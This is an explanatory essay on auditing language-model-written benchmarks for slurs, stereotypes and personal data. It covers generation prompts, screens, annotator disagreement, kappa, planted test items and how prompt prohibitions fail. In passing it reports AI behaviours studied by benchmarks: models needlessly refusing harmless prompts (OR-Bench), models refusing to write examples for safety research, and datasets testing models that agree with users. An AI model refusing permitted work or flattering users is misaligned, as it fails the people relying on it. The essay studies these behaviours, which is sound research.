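# Checking benchmarks written by language models for offensive and private content: prompt instructions, manual samples and what they establish

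## How language models write and check benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for measuring how well language models do something, such as answering questions about a passage, writing code or choosing the right software tool. Each item in the set is a prompt or task, together with its reference answer or stored response if it has one. Researchers used to write nearly all items themselves or hire crowdworkers, whom a platform pays by the task. Language models now write many items, mostly because the models are cheap to use. In *ETOM*, a benchmark for models that operate software tools, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2025) put the cost of 2,075 tasks at roughly 500 dollars.

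A language model writing test questions can include slurs or a real person's phone number. Benchmark developers usually say that their data contain no such content. Often, their evidence is that they told the model not to write it and that someone read a small sample and found none. How well this evidence supports the claim depends a good deal on how the items were produced and what the person reading the sample was looking for.

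### From seed to release

Most pipelines start with seeds, each a topic, template or example from which the model writes a group of items. *MAGPIE* (2025), a benchmark on how AI agents handle private information when they work together, used hand-prepared seeds consisting of a target domain and examples from areas like auctions and scheduling. Dong and colleagues instead scraped a public registry of tool servers (programs that let a model use outside software), kept 2,375 tools after filtering, and used the tools' names and descriptions as seeds.

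The seed goes into a generation prompt, the written instruction to the model that produces the items, called the generator. At the easiest level of ETOM, the generator was Meta's Llama-3-8B. It received a tool's description and had to write two commands that a real user might give, with "realistic example values" filled in. A generation prompt may also contain a prohibition, a line stating what the text must not contain. Dong and colleagues report that all of their prompts did, ruling out violations of personal privacy, racial discrimination, hate speech, sexual content, self-harm and the promotion of violence.

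Generators produce more items than developers want to keep, so developers then filter them. A screen is an automatic test that runs on every item. It can be a word list, a search for patterns such as phone numbers, or a classifier, which is a model trained to sort text into categories. Developers can measure how well a screen works by its sensitivity, the share of violating items it catches, and its specificity, the share of acceptable items it lets through.

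A language model can also do the screening, by reading each item that a model has written and returning a verdict. MAGPIE used Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet both to generate items and to check them. *ClaimDB* (2026), a set of factual claims to test against databases, started with about 64,000 claims from OpenAI's gpt-5, far too many for people to annotate. Because models tend to prefer their own answers, it used three judges from other companies (Microsoft, xAI and Mistral AI), with instructions to answer no when unsure. This step removed about 14% of the claims.

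People then check some or all of the items against a written standard, which is called a manual audit. The effort varies widely. For *SkillGenBench* (2026), which tests how well AI systems write reusable instructions for agents, the developers inspected all 678 candidate tasks and kept 187. By contrast, *Examining the Expanding Role of Synthetic Data Throughout the AI Development Pipeline* (2025) reports an interview with a practitioner who measured harms and would generate a dataset, scroll through it and ask whether it made sense. That hardly counts as an audit, since there was no standard to check the items against.

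Finally, the developers release the data, ideally with a record of where each item came from. The pipeline for *Taiwan Safety Benchmark and Breeze Guard* (2026) stores the seed or template, the generation settings, the reviewer and the time for every accepted item, so that anyone who finds a bad item can look up the others from the same seed. Other people then run their own models on the benchmark and collect the responses, which some of them also publish.

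### Where offensive or identifying text gets in

Identifying information means details that name or single out a real person, such as a full name with an address, an email address or a phone number. Both identifying information and offensive text can enter a benchmark at nearly every step above.

Seeds can spread offensive or private content most widely, because a problem in one seed can turn up in every item the generator writes from it. Source documents can also introduce such content. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) draws some of its questions from WildChat, a large collection of real conversations between users and a chatbot, which may include offensive or private messages. The benchmark's developers filtered the logs automatically and then read every question they had selected. Even a software registry can contain a maintainer's account name.

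A model trained on web text has seen many insults and real names, and it can produce either without a prompt that mentions them. *When 1+1 ≠ 2* (2026), a benchmark on reasoning about dates and clock time, rightly warns that synthetic generation "does not automatically guarantee" that sensitive content is absent, and it calls for both screening and human review afterward. Developers sometimes assume instead that text contains no private information if a machine wrote it. The ethics statement in *Benchmark Profiling* (2025), for instance, says that the items came from templated prompts and declares them free of personal details.

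*From Real to Synthetic* (2025) ran a safety classifier, LLaMA-Guard-3-8B, over a large set of model-written questions, which were training data and not a benchmark. The classifier flagged 0.034% of the questions for privacy and 0.027% for hate. At that privacy rate, a set of 10,000 items would contain three or four flagged ones. These flags are far from confirmed violations, and the classifier will have missed some violations.

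If the generator can search the web while it writes, offensive or private content can also come from the pages it retrieves. Those pages may have been published after the training data was collected, so the developers' cleaning of that data would not have covered them.

Developers can also create a privacy risk themselves by asking for realistic values. Given such an instruction, as in the ETOM prompt, a model will sometimes produce a harmless placeholder address and sometimes a plausible name. It is hard to tell from the name alone whether it belongs to a real person.

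The last point at which offensive content can enter a benchmark comes after all checks on the items are finished. A model under test can give an offensive answer to a harmless prompt, and that answer becomes part of the data if someone stores it and publishes it with the prompt. *BetterBench* (2024), a scheme for grading benchmarks, accounts for this by giving developers full marks on sensitive content only if they declare whether it is present in the tasks and, separately, in the expected output.

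### Validity checks and content checks

Nearly all of the checks described so far are validity checks, which test whether an item is well formed, answerable and correctly labelled. A content check tests whether the item contains anything offensive or privacy-violating. The two are easy to confuse because both use a checker and then a sample for people to read, and because developers tend to report both as quality checks.

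Dong and colleagues printed the verification prompts for ETOM. For the easiest level, the checker had to confirm that a command matched the tool's function, named the right platform, made sense without earlier conversation and sounded like a real user. None of these criteria concerns offence or privacy, so a command to email a real person's home address to a mailing list would meet all four if it named the email platform. The manual checks for quality and for offensive content were also separate. Annotators read 100 random items to see whether the queries were natural and unambiguous and the tool sequences correct, and a different random sample of 200 was checked for offensive content.

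A high validity score is little evidence that a benchmark is free of offensive or private content. In *AutoCodeBench* (2025), six professional annotators judged 87.6% of the programming problems they reviewed to be valid, meaning that the test code was correct and matched the problem description. That figure provides no information about the names and addresses in the sample data. Checking for offensive or private content doesn't establish validity either, since an inoffensive question can have a wrong answer.

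Checking for realism may even conflict with checking for private content. MAGPIE's checker had to judge whether a scenario was realistic and high-stakes, and a checker with those instructions will, if anything, favour an item with a believable full name over one with an obvious placeholder.

A content check also needs its own standard, because some benchmarks contain harmful text on purpose. For the Taiwanese benchmark, the developers chose Google's Gemini 3 Pro as the generator partly because it would write harmful examples for safety research when several other models refused, so a harmful sentence in that dataset may be intentional.

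### The 2022 model-written evaluations

The practice of having models write whole benchmarks owes much to *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez, Ringer and colleagues, 2023), which first circulated in 2022. The team, mostly at Anthropic, built 154 datasets, each testing one behaviour, such as a personality trait, a political or religious view, a stated wish for power, or a habit of agreeing with the user.

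For 133 of these, the team asked a chat model to list statements that a certain kind of person would agree with, and then statements that the same person would reject. They sampled 5,000 of each. A second model, trained to predict which replies people prefer, estimated how likely each statement's label (agree or reject) was to be right. The team kept up to 500 statements on each side, choosing those with the labels rated most likely to be right.

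Crowdworkers then validated every item in 11 of the datasets and 100 items in each of the other 122, with three workers per item. They rated how well the question tested the described behaviour on a scale from 1 to 5, chose the correct answer, and said whether the correct answer was unclear. The average rating was 4.4, and a majority of the workers agreed with the label on 95.5% of items. This was careful work by the standards of the field, but it checked only validity. Nobody asked the workers whether an item was offensive or described a real person.

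Two of the team's own examples show what such questions let through. For one dataset the generator had to write statements that the philosopher Derek Parfit would disagree with, and it produced "I support slavery". The label is correct. Perez and colleagues present the item as a case of a misunderstood instruction, since almost anyone would disagree and the statement therefore says little about Parfit in particular. A content reader would stop at the sentence for another reason. (In fairness, the project also wanted statements that a psychopath would endorse, so a ban on unpleasant sentences would have defeated its purpose.)

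The other example comes from the tests for agreeing with the user, for which the generator wrote short first-person biographies to put in front of each question. One gives a first name and surname, an age of 38, and a doctoral programme in computer science at MIT. The team found the samples reasonable and left out the filtering step, and the workers checked the labels. The person is presumably invented, but none of the checks the team describes for these items was designed to confirm that.

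Separate statements about content became more common later, partly because conference checklists ask for them. A typical one appears in *MARS* (2024), a benchmark on reasoning about changes in events. Its developers ran Microsoft's Azure content filter at its highest setting on prompts and responses, read 500 random entries, found nothing offensive and concluded that the dataset was safe. The ETOM statement of 2025 follows it almost word for word, but the sample is 200 instead of 500, and a prohibition in the prompt replaces the filter. The second change is larger, because a filter checks each text after the model has written it, whereas a prohibition only instructs the model beforehand, and somebody still has to check the output to see whether the model complied.

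### What validity missed in 2025

In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) tested how far one can trust a sample that looks good, checking validity and difficulty but not content. They had GPT-4-Turbo write new versions of two reading-comprehension benchmarks, CondaQA (on negation) and DROP (on quantities), under the same criteria as the originals, which crowdworkers had written with care.

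The team revised its prompts over many rounds. After each promising revision, one author read 16 outputs, and the team moved to a larger sample once all 16 were valid or further changes had stopped helping. The final prompt for DROP questions produced 16 valid questions out of 16, but validity was 88.7% on a larger sample of about 100. For CondaQA questions it was 72.8%. The lower validity on the larger DROP sample is not very surprising, because a prompt with a true validity of 88.7% will produce 16 valid questions in a row about one time in seven, and the team had been revising the prompt until the small sample looked right.

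Sixteen NLP researchers compared how closely the generated items and the human-written originals followed the guidelines, and often preferred the generated ones. But when Gill and colleagues ran five language models on both versions, the generated one was generally easier. GPT-4o, for example, scored 61.7 on the original DROP questions and 84.8 on the generated ones. The exception was Llama-3.3-70B, which ranked first of the five on the human-written version of CondaQA and last on the generated version, counting only the groups of related questions that a model answered entirely correctly.

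The study covers two datasets and a single generator from April 2024, and a current model might well write harder questions. The result about the expert reviewers is more likely to remain true. They checked each item against the guidelines and approved the items, but missed the loss of difficulty because they were not judging difficulty.

### Ten thousand items and a sample of one hundred

Suppose a research group builds a benchmark of 10,000 items by having a language model write 50 items from each of 200 seeds. The prompt forbids offensive content and identifying information. The group then reads 100 of the items and finds nothing wrong.

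The researchers now have to write an ethics statement, and they would like to say that the benchmark contains no offensive or private content. That is a claim about prevalence, the share of all 10,000 items that violate the standard, and they have read only 100 of them. A sample with no violations can support an upper limit, which is the highest prevalence still compatible with the sample at a stated confidence, commonly 95%. The calculation is short, but it relies on assumptions about the sample. The 100 items might come from 100 different seeds, or they might be all the items from just two. The researchers might also have read for slurs and skimmed past names. The residual risk, meaning the harm that violating items can still do after all the checks, depends on who sees those items as well as on how many are left.

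## Deciding what counts as offensive, and how far readers agree

Suppose two members of a research group read the same 100 benchmark items. One flags a story in which a football fan calls the referee an idiot, and the other doesn't. Neither has made a mistake, because nobody has told them whether mild insults count. If the group then reports that it found nothing offensive, that result mostly reflects the readers' own standards, and an outsider can't repeat the check or dispute it.

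The standard for what counts as offensive has to be written down before readers start checking items. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate speech datasets, distinguishes prescriptive guidelines, which ask every reader to apply one interpretation, from descriptive guidelines, which try to capture how readers' own judgements vary. A content check mostly needs prescriptive guidelines, because it ends in a decision to keep or remove each item. Someone still has to choose the interpretation. *Handling and Presenting Harmful Text in NLP Research* (Kirk, Birhane and colleagues, 2022) argues that the experience of people who suffer abuse should shape the definition, because people in privileged positions are badly placed to recognise abuse.

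### What the standard has to cover

Slurs and direct abuse are the easiest kinds of offensive content to define, but even they require more than a list of words. The standard also needs rules for slurs quoted from historical documents and slurs that speakers use about their own group.

Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2025), in *OR-Bench*, published definitions that show how much the details matter. Their benchmark consists of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, and it measures how often chat models refuse them needlessly. In their definitions, hate targets people for their race, religion, disability or a similar trait, so hateful remarks about chess players count as harassment instead. Sexual content means text intended to arouse, or text promoting sexual services, which leaves sex education alone. Violence covers any depiction of death or injury. That would take in a good many history questions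 if the instructions didn't also exempt text that only seeks knowledge. (The privacy category concerns illegal access to information, so an item that simply prints someone's home address could pass. Identifying information needs its own standard.)

Implicit insults contain no word that a reader could look up. Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025), in *ModelCitizens*, collected ratings of machine-written posts about minorities. One post says to "keep them from coming here in the first place" without naming anyone, and the dataset labels the target as Asian people. Another says that all Asians love kung fu movies, a stereotype with no overt hostility. For cases like these, a standard can include a test of whether the text assigns a trait to people because of their group, with examples that meet the test and examples that don't.

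A scale of rudeness may miss offensive content. In *What's Taboo for You?*, Ferrara, Picascia and colleagues (2025) had linguists sort sentences into four levels (polite, informal, derogatory and taboo). The definitions depend largely on wording, so a courteous sentence that contains an offensive assumption might well be rated polite. But their readers could also answer "difficult to say", an option worth copying because it keeps doubtful items from being counted as clean.

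Some text is offensive in one culture but not in another. *The "Knowledge-Behavior Gap" in Cultural Taboo Safety of Large Language Models* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a green hat, which has happy associations in Saudi Arabia but in China implies that a man's wife is unfaithful. The paper collects more than 2,000 taboos from 77 countries and territories, and finds that a model can identify a taboo when asked directly and still break it. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly answered 71% of direct questions in English about taboos. When the taboo was hidden inside an everyday request, a model acting as judge rated 87% of Gemini's responses offensive. Newer models may do better, but a generator's correct answers about a custom do not guarantee that the items it writes will respect that custom.

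General safety tests also miss this kind of offence. In *Beyond Cultural Knowledge* (Altinisik, Mubarek and colleagues, 2026), native Arabic speakers rated six models' answers to 1,623 sensitive prompts from 1 (strongly inappropriate) to 5 (fully appropriate). All six models scored above 89 on general safety benchmarks, but their average ratings ranged from 2.71 to 3.84, and models with higher safety scores tended to have lower ratings. No team can check a benchmark against every culture, so the standard should name the countries and languages it covers.

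### Benchmarks that contain harmful text on purpose

Kirk and colleagues distinguish harmful text that researchers seek, for example to train a hate speech detector, from harmful text they come across while working on something else. The Taiwanese safety benchmark includes harmful examples on purpose, so a useful check would look for harmful text outside the places where the test needs it.

OR-Bench shows why deciding what counts as offensive takes work. Cui and colleagues had Mixtral 8x7B, an open model with few safety restrictions, write 2,000 toxic prompts in each of ten categories. The same model then rewrote each toxic prompt as five prompts that were supposed to be harmless. Model judges sorted the results, and the release contained 80,000 prompts labelled safe, a subset of about 1,000 hard ones and a separate set of 600 toxic ones. If a harmful prompt ends up in the safe set, someone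 reads it without warning, and a model that rightly refuses it loses marks for being overcautious.

A benchmark like this needs a separate standard for each field. A prompt that tests whether a model will write a threat may contain a threat, but the reference answer, the category description and the worked example in the documentation should not. Even in the toxic set, some content is unnecessary. A prompt asking for help with stalking works as well with an invented victim as with a real one, and a prompt about tax fraud doesn't need a racial slur.

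### What nobody can see one item at a time

Items that offend nobody individually, such as a word problem about a nurse who loses track of her shifts, can still repeat a stereotype across a benchmark. Suppose 60 of the research group's 10,000 items feature a nurse, and the nurse is a woman in all 60. A reader who judges each item separately will pass them all. Reading a sample doesn't help much, because a random 100 items would include two or more of the nurses only about one time in eight.

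Language models often give nearly all the workers they describe in an occupation the same gender. *Generating the Modal Worker* (2025) reports on over 1.5 million profiles of workers in 41 occupations, written by four models. In the typical occupation, every profile from the DeepSeek model had the same gender, as did every profile from the Mistral model. One gender made up more than 90% of the profiles in 31 of the occupations with GPT-4, and in 20 with Gemini, the most varied of the four.

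Models sometimes over-represent women, contrary to the traditional pattern of gender bias. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) found that a base model (one without later training as an assistant) assumed a higher share of women than US labour statistics show in nearly all of 84 occupations. *GenderBench* (2025) tested 12 models on creative writing and found that they over-represented women as characters, while placing men mostly in stereotypically male roles.

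A count over the whole set can show this. For each occupation, a script finds the items that mention it, infers the character's gender from pronouns and nouns such as "mother", and counts the women, the men and the characters whose gender is unspecified. The developers must also choose and state a comparison, such as an even split or the labour statistics. The 60 nurses, all women, fail either comparison. Even if the developers expect nine nurses in ten to be women, chance would produce 60 out of 60 less than once in 500 tries. That calculation treats each nurse as a separate draw, which overstates the evidence when many of the items come from one seed, so the script should count seeds as well.

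Counting by occupation finds only the stereotypes someone thought to look for. A broader method compares how often two words appear together with how often they would if they were unrelated. If "man" appears in 20% of items and "football" in 1%, unrelated words would appear together in 0.2% of them, and a rate of 0.6% would be three times that. The logarithm of this ratio is called pointwise mutual information. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025) applied the measure to pairs of sentences in which GPT-4 had written the second sentence to follow from, contradict or be neutral toward the first. When the first sentence was about a man, "bikini" was among the words most strongly linked to the contradictions. Associations with race and ethnicity were weaker, possibly because GPT-4 seldom mentioned either, so finding no strong associations there would be weak evidence that the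 text is free of stereotypes.

### How much readers disagree

A written standard reduces disagreement about single items, but some remains. Suvarna and colleagues measured the remaining disagreement on posts written by a language model, which are close to the kind of text a benchmark might contain. They recruited 828 people in the United States and collected six ratings per post, three from members of the group the post was about and three from other people. The two sets of raters disagreed about whether a post was toxic in 27.5% of cases.

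Outsiders called posts toxic more often overall, particularly posts about women, Black people and LGBTQ+ people. But for posts about Asian people, outsiders more often missed harm that Asian readers saw. A team with no readers from any of these groups would therefore tend to delete too much about some of them and too little about others.

The study also reports Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when readers agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. Alpha was between 0.30 and 0.47, depending on the group. Agreement in other datasets is similar or lower. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) lists an alpha of 0.27 for a large collection of toxicity ratings and 0.24 for a safety dataset with 123 ratings per item. Adding readers evidently doesn't produce agreement, though it allows disagreement to be measured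 more precisely.

Some disagreements between readers don't affect a benchmark's content check, because an item labelled either "hateful" or "offensive" would fail. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) reanalysed HateXplain, a dataset in which readers labelled posts as hateful, offensive or normal, and found disagreement on 48.7% of 15,383 training posts. In the test set, readers disagreed on 950 of 1,924 posts, but in 405 of these they were choosing only between "hateful" and "offensive". On the other 545 posts, or 28% of the test set, one reader chose "normal" and another chose "hateful" or "offensive".

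One remedy, suggested by Kirk and colleagues' argument, is to recruit readers from the group concerned. This helps with harm that outsiders overlook, but it doesn't bring consensus. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) asked 21 people to judge posts containing a slur that their own community has partly reclaimed, with 100 posts for each of three slurs. Agreement (alpha) was 0.21, 0.15 and 0.06. The study was small, the readers deliberately got no training, and the posts often gave little clue to who was speaking, all of which would lower agreement. Even so, with agreement as low as 0.06, it's hard to treat one reader's judgement as representative of a community.

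In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) looked for the sources of disagreement in four English datasets of harmful language, using a statistical model that allowed for differences between individual readers and between texts. In two of the datasets, no characteristic of the readers had a clear effect by itself. Combinations of reader and text mattered more. In one dataset, for example, hateful words influenced older readers' ratings more than younger readers'. Readers' opinions about the particular post, such as whether a site should remove it, also predicted their ratings. When the team split one dataset's readers into two demographically similar halves, only about half of the effects appeared in both, so balancing a panel by age and gender does not guarantee a representative verdict. The team suggests focusing on particular items instead, for example by having many women of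 different backgrounds read those with slurs against women.

The texts in these studies are contentious by design. Readers of an ordinary benchmark would agree about nearly every item and disagree mostly about the few that a content check is meant to find. Some disagreement can't be resolved by discussion. On the most contested answers in the Arabic study, some readers gave a rating of 1 and others a 5, with coherent reasons for both.

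The developers therefore need a rule for combining several verdicts into one. According to *Web(er) of Hate*, 48 hate speech datasets use the majority verdict. Yerukola, Gabriel and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gesture*, rejected that rule for their study of gestures such as crossed fingers, which mean good luck in the United States but can offend women in parts of Vietnam. Five people from the region judged each gesture, and it counted as offensive if three of them found it at least rude or if even one found it hateful. The researchers asked them whether other people might take offence, so the answers drew on what they knew about the people around them as well as on their own feelings.

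A low threshold like this suits a benchmark, because a generator can easily replace a deleted item. But given how outsiders rated the posts in ModelCitizens, deleting an item at the first objection risks removing too many of the items that mention Black people, women or LGBTQ+ people. It would be better to send a flagged item to a second reader who knows the group than to delete it automatically.

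### Two experts and 38 prompts

High agreement between readers does not necessarily prove that a check worked. Cui and colleagues had two experts independently label the hard subset of OR-Bench, 1,319 prompts that were all supposed to be safe. At least one expert flagged 38 prompts (2.9%), and the paper reports agreement above 97.0%.

That second number adds nothing to the first. Both experts left 1,281 of the 1,319 prompts unflagged, so they agreed on at least 97.1% of them. Depending on how they judged the other 38, agreement could have been anywhere from 97.1%, if they never flagged the same prompt, to 100%, if they flagged exactly the same ones. An agreement rate "above 97.0%" therefore doesn't show whether the two experts applied the same standard.

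The usual remedy is to correct for chance. Cohen's kappa, the common measure for two readers, is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

where chance agreement is what two readers would reach if each flagged items at their usual rate but at random. If each expert had flagged 19 prompts and none of them were the same, kappa would be about −0.01, slightly worse than chance. If they had both flagged 19 and split the other 19 between them, it would be about 0.66. The paper doesn't give the overlap, so there is no way to tell which is closer.

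Kappa can be low even when readers are good if few items violate the rules, as is usually the case in content checks. The table below assumes two readers who each catch 90% of violating items, pass 99% of acceptable ones and make their mistakes independently. Only the share of violating items changes from row to row.

| Share of items that violate the standard | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
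| 50% | 90.0% | 0.80 |
| 1% | 97.9% | 0.42 |
| 0.1% | 98.0% | 0.07 |

As violations become rarer, raw agreement rises and kappa collapses. At a prevalence of 0.1%, most of the flags are false alarms, and two readers seldom raise the same false alarm. If neither reader flags anything, which is the result that developers hope for, kappa comes to zero divided by zero and has no value at all. (Rarity doesn't explain the low alphas in ModelCitizens, where between a third and a half of the posts about each group were toxic.)

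A paper is more informative if it reports how many items both readers flagged, how many only the first flagged, and how many only the second flagged. Anyone can calculate their preferred agreement coefficient from those counts.

On review, Cui and colleagues decided that most of the 38 prompts were difficult but safe, partly because some models had given harmless answers to them. About nine remained debatable, such as a question about legal ways to "bypass" customs, and the team kept these in the benchmark. This is defensible for a test built from borderline prompts, but it means that the team settled on its final standard after the experts had applied an earlier one.

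### A panel of model judges

Two experts could not have read all 80,000 prompts, so Cui and colleagues had a panel of three models, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, sort them by majority vote. To test the panel, they gave 100 prompts to the models, three paid workers and one of the paper's authors, who served as the expert. The panel was right on 93% of the prompts, the expert on 94% and the workers on 71% to 78%. The workers agreed with each other only 43% of the time. The paper concludes that the panel does better than human raters at this task.

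The problem is that the test counted the panel's own vote when deciding the correct label, which was the majority vote of all five participants. Whenever the other four split evenly, the panel's vote decided the label, so the panel couldn't be wrong. The expert and each worker had the same advantage, but this rule most helps participants who tend to agree with one another.

The test also included few toxic prompts. The published percentages fit 75 safe prompts and 25 toxic ones, so the panel's 16% miss rate means it missed four toxic prompts. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 36% (a two-sided 95% interval). Cui and colleagues calculate that if 10% of prompts were toxic before sorting, 1.8% of those that passed would be toxic, or about 1,450 in a set of 80,000. They add that the starting share was actually lower than 10%. With a miss rate of 36%, the same calculation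 gives 4%, or 3,200 prompts.

The choice of judges also affected what counted as toxic. The team tried Claude 3 Opus but left it out because it labelled many prompts toxic that the other models labelled safe. It agreed with Llama on 56% of prompts and with Gemini on 53%, while GPT-4 agreed with each of those two on more than 80%. Claude may well have been too strict for this purpose. But the team chose the remaining models partly because they agreed with each other, so their agreement is not evidence that their labels are right.

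The workers' poor performance also has more than one possible explanation. They judged a request for "controversial methods for gaining wealth quickly" to be illegal, which Cui and colleagues attribute to a lack of specialist knowledge. An equally plausible explanation is that the instructions left it unclear whether "controversial" implies wrongdoing.

### Testing readers with planted items

Agreement between readers can't show whether they catch violations, since two tired readers may miss the same ones. A direct test is to hide known violations among the items and count how many each reader finds.

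Someone other than the readers writes the planted items in the style of the benchmark, and a second person confirms that each one breaks the written standard. The organisers then scatter these items through the readers' batches and keep a list so that they can remove them all before release. The share of planted items that a reader flags estimates that reader's sensitivity.

Suppose the research group plants 40 items, ten for each kind of content in its standard. A reader catches all ten slurs, all ten sexual or violent passages, seven of the ten implicit insults and two of the ten items that offend in one culture only. The overall rate is 29 out of 40, or 73%, but it means little unless real violations come in the same proportions. The separate rates are more useful, and here they suggest finding another reader for the cultural items. They are still rough, because a reader who catches ten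 out of ten might have a true sensitivity of only 74%. A reader with that sensitivity would catch all ten about 5% of the time. The corresponding figure is 86% for 20 out of 20 and 95% for 60 out of 60.

Estimates of a reader's sensitivity, the share of planted violations they catch, will usually be too high. People tend to plant obvious violations, and a reader who meets one every few items stays more alert than one who has seen only arithmetic for an hour. It helps to plant subtle items and spread them thinly over many batches. The test also works only for violations that everyone involved accepts as violations. A contested item has no correct answer, so the result to report is the share of readers who objected. An upper limit on prevalence has to allow for the measured sensitivity, since a reader who misses a quarter of the violations will report too few.

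Planting violations means deliberately showing readers unpleasant text, and the benchmark items may contain more of it. Kirk and colleagues point out that people who don't expect harmful text are less likely to have prepared for it, which probably applies to someone checking a set of word problems. They recommend briefing readers about the likely content, checking in with them regularly, limiting how much they see, offering psychological support and holding a discussion at the end. Regular contact is harder with crowdworkers hired through a third party, which is a reason to keep the worst material away from them.

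Briefing readers doesn't spoil a test with planted items, because they can know that some items are planted without knowing which. Chance and colleagues screened out volunteers who were uncomfortable with the task and let the others stop at any time. Masking slurs would spare readers some distress, but Kirk and colleagues note that it can make the text harder to judge. The organisers write the planted items themselves and don't need to make them as vile as possible, because a planted item only has to break the standard.

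## Instructing the generator, and finding out whether the instruction worked

Once a research group has a written standard for offensive content, the easiest way to use it is to put a short version, usually a prohibition of a sentence or two, into the generation prompt. Some prohibitions list several kinds of content, as ETOM's did. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026) tested five general versions, including "Do not generate toxic or offensive content." Other prohibitions concern a single problem, as in *StereoTales*, where Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) told models to write stories that did not "propagate or rely on stereotypes".

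A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability based on all the text so far, and the software picks one, usually at random in proportion to those probabilities. The prohibition is part of that text. It normally makes insults less likely but doesn't remove them from the vocabulary. Common settings discard the least likely tokens at each step, with or without a prohibition, but an offensive word can be likely enough to remain. If a generator would write one offensive item in 1,000 and the prohibition halves that rate, a set of 10,000 items will still contain about five. A ban on personal details has the same limitation, and the model may also lack the information to distinguish a real person's name from an invented one.

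Software can enforce some rules more strictly by blocking any token that would break them. *TreeCoder* (2025) tried this on small open models that kept adding explanations to their programs after an instruction to write only code. With the rule enforced during generation, two of them went from almost never complying to producing usable code in more than 30% and 40% of cases. But a program has to be able to recognise a violation while the text is still unfinished. It can do this for a list of slurs, but hardly for an implied insult, since offensive meaning often emerges only from a complete passage, as Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?*

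### One forbidden word, 40,000 answers

*Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) gives the most detailed measurement of how prohibitions fail. The study tested one open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on 2,500 prompts that each had an obvious one-word answer. The prompts included idioms with the last word missing, facts such as the capital of France, and some deliberately surreal sentences. In one version the model only had to answer in one word, while in the other the prompt also named the obvious answer and told the model not to use it.

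Rana first calculated the prior probability, P₀, that the model would give that word when nothing forbade it. The model then answered each prompt 16 times with the prohibition in place, for a total of 40,000 answers, and a program counted those that contained the forbidden word. When P₀ was below 0.2, 5% of answers broke the rule. The rate was 14%, 21% and 22% in the next three bands, and 44% when P₀ was 0.8 or more.

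Rana summarised the trend with a logistic curve, a standard way to model a probability because its predictions always lie between 0 and 1:

violation rate = 1 / (1 + e^(2.95 − 2.76 × P₀))

The curve gives a violation rate of 5% for a word with a prior probability near zero, 17% at 0.5 and 45% at 1. Its slope coefficient is 2.76, with a 95% interval of 2.53 to 3.01, so the upward trend in the average violation rate is well established. However, prompts with the same prior probability often had very different violation rates.

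The differences were large even among the prompts with the highest prior probabilities. For 465 of these, the model's most likely answer obeyed the rule, and the prohibition cut the forbidden word's probability by an average of 0.90. For the other 438, the most likely answer broke the rule, and the average cut was only 0.19. Without the prohibition, the two groups looked almost identical inside the model. With it, they separated only in the last six of the model's 28 layers. Someone who knew only how the model behaved without the rule could therefore have estimated the overall failure rate, but not which prompts would fail.

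Sometimes the prohibition made the forbidden word more likely. This happened in 27% of the prompts where the most likely answer broke the rule and in 13% of those where it didn't, or roughly one prompt in six overall. Part of the gap between 27% and 13% is built into the comparison, because a prompt counts as a failure only if the word is likely after the instruction. But the increase itself is real, and among words with a low prior probability it was the typical way to fail. A more common failure overall (40%) was that the instruction lowered the word's probability, but by too little. (An earlier version of the paper contained several errors. Rana reran every experiment for the corrected version, so older citations may give different numbers.)

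These rates don't carry over to offensive content in a benchmark. The study covers one fairly small model, and current frontier models may follow such instructions much better. The task was also unusually hard, because a model that has to name the capital of France in one word without using "Paris" has no good answer left. A generator writing a word problem about trains has many inoffensive ways to do it.

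If we extrapolate the curve to an insult with a prior probability of 0.1%, the formula predicts a violation rate of 5%, which would mean that forbidding the insult makes it 50 times as common. This prediction is a poor guide to ordinary writing, because even the words with low prior probabilities in Rana's data were the right answers to their prompts, while an insult is seldom the right answer to a word problem.

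The rest of the prompt can plausibly weaken a prohibition here too. The prohibition should be weakest where the seed itself calls for the forbidden content, as with a scene about a school bully or the transcript of an angry council meeting. A group that has time to read only some of the items would do well to start with those from such seeds.

### White bears and programming rules

*Don't Think of the White Bear* (Mann, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) is named after a psychology experiment in which people who tried not to think of a white bear thought of it anyway. The team gave nine open models 5,000 templated prompts, each with a topic, an instruction not to mention a certain word, and then up to about 1,000 tokens of other text. In most of the models, the forbidden word was more probable soon after the instruction than at the end of the longest texts. The effect was strongest when the other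 text was about the same topic. In GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model and one of the largest tested, the effect was close to zero or reversed.

This is weaker evidence than it seems. The study's main measure compared short prompts with long ones, and a word that has just appeared in a text tends to be more probable whether or not anyone has forbidden it. The study also measured probabilities, not finished text, so it doesn't show how often a model would have written the word.

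For current models, the evidence doesn't support a rule about where to put a prohibition in the generation prompt, such as placing it at the end. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) ran 1,650 sessions with three frontier models and found no detectable effect from the instruction's position or from the length of the file around it. The kind of task made more difference. However, the study used a deliberately trivial instruction, and "write nothing offensive" requires more judgement.

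Developers also often hear that they should tell a model what to do rather than what not to do. *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (Tang, 2026) is relevant to that advice but didn't test it directly. Models received 12 programming tasks, each with four rules that fitted the way a model would normally write the program and two that went against it, such as a ban on the usual way of styling a web page. Over 247 runs, the models followed 99.8% of the ordinary rules and 90.5% of the contrary ones. Most of the failures involved styling rules in two tasks, which the models broke in more than 80% of runs.

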